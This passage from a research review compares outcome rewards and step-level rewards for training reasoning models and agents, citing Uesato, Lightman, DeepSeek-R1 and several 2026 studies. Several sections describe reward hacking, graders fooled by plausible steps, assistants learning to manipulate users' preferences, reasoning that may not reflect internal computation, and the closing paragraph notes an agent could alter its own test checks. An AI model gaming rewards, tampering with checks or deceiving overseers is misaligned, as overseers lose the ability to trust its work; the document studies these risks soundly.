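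Training on final answers and training on intermediate steps led to similar final-answer accuracy, although a final answer takes at most four tokens to write and a full solution takes hundreds. Faulty reasoning was much more common after training on final answers alone. The rates in the last column are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure would be 7.9 percent if both raters had to find an error, and 31.7 percent if one rater was enough.

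The outcome-trained reward model reduced faulty reasoning as well as wrong answers. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but only 77 percent of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a wrong step is easier for the model than working out the answer. Fan and colleagues later relied on a similar effect to train their judge from verdicts.

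Lightman and colleagues used the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and graders built from GPT-4. Labellers graded 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed them wrong-answer solutions that the current grader rated highly, because the grader had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The final step-trained grader scored a solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was right. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the step-trained grader reached 72.9 percent, an outcome-trained grader 63.8 percent and a majority vote 61.3 percent.

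The two graders had learned from different solutions, and the outcome-trained one had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second study that varied only the supervision. They used the large step grader in place of human labellers and trained much smaller graders on identical sets of up to 200 solutions per problem. One small grader learned from the large grader's grade for each step, another only from its grade for the whole solution, and a third only from a check of the final answer. Step grades gave the best results at every training set size. Whole-solution grades worked better than answer checks because the large grader rejected solutions that had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

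This study held the number of solutions equal but not the cost of grading them, and checking a final answer automatically costs almost nothing. Lightman and colleagues similarly explain the earlier result on GSM8K by saying that a little step supervision can perform about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

Neither paper's main result shows which signal trains a better solver. Lightman and colleagues never trained the solver on their grades. Uesato and colleagues did, and they report error rates when the solver gives one answer per problem, without selecting among several. A model trained on human solutions had an error rate of 41.1 percent. Further training lowered this to 35.0 percent with final-answer checks, 34.4 percent with a step-trained grader and 31.2 percent with an outcome-trained grader. Training with step grades was therefore barely better than training with final-answer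 checks, at least with the 1,560 human-graded solutions available.

### Final-answer rewards at scale

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that a final-answer reward can be enough to train a strong reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train a base model with 671 billion parameters. The reward checked only the final answer and whether the output followed a required format. During 10,400 updates, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though the reward did not measure either behavior.

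DeepSeek also tried learned step rewards and dropped them. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also concluded that a learned step grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what the rewards were meant to encourage. Retraining the grader would have required more computation and complicated training. They still found such graders useful for ranking finished solutions. The researchers were describing their experience rather than a controlled comparison, and they say their failure does not prove the approach can't work.

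The success fits the theory that outcome rewards work when the base model already produces good solutions often enough. DeepSeek's base model was pretrained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. In early trials, similar training did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of two smaller base models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Size was not the only factor, because another model with 7 billion parameters, pretrained specifically for mathematics, reached 22.3 percent after such training, compared with 7.9 percent for its instruction-tuned version.

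DeepSeek also compared outcome rewards with step labels on a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 updates with outcome rewards, and 72.6 percent when it was instead trained on 800,000 samples written by DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model therefore learned far more from a strong teacher's full solutions than from rewards for its own attempts. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned much of its skill from outcome rewards, so large-scale training on final answers can produce the step labels that other models learn from.

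### Step rewards with and without a reference solution

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) ran a small controlled experiment in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, changing only the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. The outcome reward checked the final answer. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for overly long solutions.

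| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The step reward was ahead by 10 points, but it also revealed which calculations appear in a correct solution, which in effect gave the model part of a step label. The experiment therefore doesn't show that grading each step would help if the grader had only the final answer. Step rewards estimated from completions have no such outside information, and they did not beat GRPO in the equal-time comparison described earlier.

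Palandye and colleagues rated 22 percent of solutions to 45 test problems as logically valid after training on steps alone, compared with 40 percent after training on final answers and 56 percent before any training. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports higher step validity for the step reward. Solutions from the step-trained model differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average and often contained repeated or contradictory steps. Combining the two rewards, with a weight of 0.9 on steps, gave 60 percent valid solutions, so even a small reward for the final answer may have helped keep the reasoning coherent. These rates are uncertain because the test included only 45 problems.

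A step reward can also prevent outcome training from making a model worse at some problems. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the weight of a reward for matching the steps of a reference solution in logic problems. With an outcome reward alone, the trained model did worse than the pretrained model on abductive problems, which require finding the best explanation of some facts. A weight of 0.2 on the steps was enough to recover the loss.

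### Tasks too long to complete by luck

A language model acting as an agent may issue dozens of commands before anyone can check the result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, identifies assigning credit to individual steps as a central problem, because a single reward at the end provides less and noisier information about each step as tasks get longer.

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, and such groups become common when success is rare. A group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 99 percent of the time if each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, but only 8 percent of the time if the chance is 1 percent. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes this loss of signal on tasks that are too hard and on those the model has already mastered. The paper nevertheless argues that outcome rewards can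 be enough for long interactive tasks if the training procedure prevents this loss.

*SOLAR-RL* (2026) found that more detailed rewards had a clear advantage on long Android app tasks, which required at least 14 actions. In one setting, a model trained using GRPO with a single reward at the end stopped improving after 200 updates and fell into repetitive loops, while a model trained with a method that assigned credit to earlier actions kept improving.

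Another option is to give partial credit for the final result. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. A set of automatic checks tested the result of each task. Many tasks were too hard for the model to complete, so a reward for passing every check was almost always zero. They therefore used

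reward = number of checks passed / 20.

Yang and colleagues call this a process reward, but the model receives it only once, at the end of the attempt, so in this report's terms it is a more detailed outcome reward. The number of checks passed is divided by 20 for every task, so passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. The researchers chose this over the fraction of each task's checks passed because they had designed harder tasks to have more checks, each meant to require a similar amount of work.

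They report three training runs, tested on the 89 tasks of a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Reward | Training tasks | Starting model | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checks or nothing | about 15,000 public tasks | base model | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Number of checks passed | about 37,000 generated tasks | fine-tuned model | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Number of checks passed | 15,000 selected generated tasks | fine-tuned model | 49.4% | 64.0% |

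The gains were 3.4 points with the all-or-nothing reward and 10.5 and 14.6 points with the count. But the first run also used different tasks, a different starting model and less stable training techniques. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run an ablation that changes only the reward, so the size of its effect is unknown. The scores of the last two runs differ by fewer than four benchmark tasks, and repeated tests of the same model can differ by about three. The 64.0 percent is also the best result among the versions they tested during training.

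The training algorithm also mattered. Yang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each state and uses changes in that value to credit individual steps. They also tried GRPO with the same reward on the 15,000 selected tasks. The model trained with GRPO solved 51.7 percent of the benchmark after both 10 and 20 updates, while the one trained with PPO solved 56.2 percent after 10. The GRPO trial was short, but it suggests that giving partial credit at the end does not remove the need to identify which steps earned it.

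Rewarding an agent for the number of checks it passes can also encourage it to keep working to pass a few more. In earlier trials on a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues saw attempts grow longer without limit. In the final run, the average number of commands per attempt doubled to about 21 and then levelled off. But on the benchmark, the trained model used an average of 94 turns per task, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning.

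### Right answers from wrong steps

A solution can reach the right answer even when some of its steps make no sense. In an example from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a model was asked how many hours of reading remain for someone who is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model correctly found that 120 pages remained. It then calculated the reading speed as 60 − 90 = −30 pages, ignored the minus sign and gave the correct answer of 4 hours.

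Estimates of how often solutions with correct answers contain wrong steps vary widely. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from a mathematics training set. It found that 18 percent of the steps were wrong in solutions with correct answers, and that half the steps were right in solutions with incorrect answers. A reward based only on the final answer and applied equally to every step would therefore reinforce many mistakes and discourage many correct steps.

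*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, found hardly any mismatches between answers and reasoning on 500 MATH problems. The two studies used different problems and judging methods, and one counted individual steps while the other judged whole solutions. An error that the model later corrects would count as a wrong step but might not make the whole solution invalid.

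Mismatches were much more common when the same study asked models to say which of two responses was better and explain why. Models often chose the better response but gave a flawed explanation. The rate was 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a smaller model trained as a judge. A model that reasons badly will still choose correctly between two responses about half the time, but it will rarely get the right answer to a mathematics problem, which has many possible answers. Parity has the same weakness as the two-way choice because its answer is a single bit.

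These errors matter most when people use the reasoning itself. A student who copies a faulty method may get the next problem wrong, and a reader may be unable to trust a correct answer without sound evidence for it. Checking the final answer cannot catch these errors. Faulty reasoning can also make it harder to tell which answers to trust. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30 percent of problems on which its reward model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell to about a fifth for the model trained on human solutions, but only to about a third for the one trained on final answers.

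### The case for reasoning that people endorse

Some researchers favour step grades even when they don't improve accuracy, because the grades reward reasoning that people can understand and approve of. Uesato and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded for an outcome, such as its users' overall satisfaction, might learn to change what users want so that they become easier to please. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, training does not encourage such manipulation, because an action's reward does not increase if it later changes their preferences.

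Safer training methods sometimes make a model less capable, a loss called an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argue that step supervision has a "negative alignment tax", because it made their graders more accurate as well as easier to interpret. But this result comes from using the graders to choose among finished solutions to mathematics problems, and Lightman and colleagues say it is unknown whether it extends to other fields. Uesato and colleagues expect feedback on steps and feedback on final answers to differ more outside mathematics. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other fields a model may well get a higher rating by manipulating someone.

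The main practical objection to grading intermediate steps is that graders have to understand the work. An engineer can measure a computer chip's size and power consumption without knowing why its layout is good, but grading each design decision takes expert knowledge. DeepSeek adds that training a model to imitate human reasoning may prevent it from finding better methods. Its own model, which was free to reason in any way that reached the right answer, wrote solutions that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. A reward for keeping to one language made them more readable but slightly reduced performance.

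Approving the written steps also doesn't guarantee that the model reasons that way internally. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of the computation takes place inside the network, and the written steps need not describe it. This weakens the safety argument most when a model might deceive its overseers.

### Fooling the grader

A learned grader can reward steps that merely look correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that such errors do more harm than unfairly low grades, because overvaluing a bad step pushes the model towards flawed reasoning, while undervaluing a good one mainly delays its discovery. The paper's method reduces this bias but sometimes rejects more correct steps.

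Training on a large set of human grades does not ensure a reliable grader. Fan and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the grades that Lightman and colleagues collected scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, while Fan and colleagues' own smaller judge scored 85.2. The two graders were built from different models, and only the smaller one writes out its reasoning before it grades, so the gap does not show that human grades are worse than verdicts.

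Automatic measures of reasoning quality can backfire in the same way. One such measure removes some of the reasoning and rewards the model if its answer changes, since this suggests that the answer depended on the missing part. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models can exploit this by writing less useful reasoning. Their answers then become closer to guesses, which change easily no matter what is removed. After training with two rewards of this kind, 41 and 31 percent of reasoning steps were informative, compared with 52 percent after training on outcomes alone. Another measure inserts mistakes into the reasoning and rewards a changed answer, which can discourage a model from correcting errors.

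One response, proposed in *VeriGate* (2026), is to use the final-answer check to determine when step grades count. This requires a trustworthy checker, which is easier to build for a mathematics answer than for an agent's work on a computer. In Yang and colleagues' terminal experiments, the checks ran on the virtual machine that the agent controlled, and nothing would have detected tampering while they ran. The researchers had removed tasks that looked easy to exploit, but an agent could still, in principle, have altered the checks instead of doing the task.
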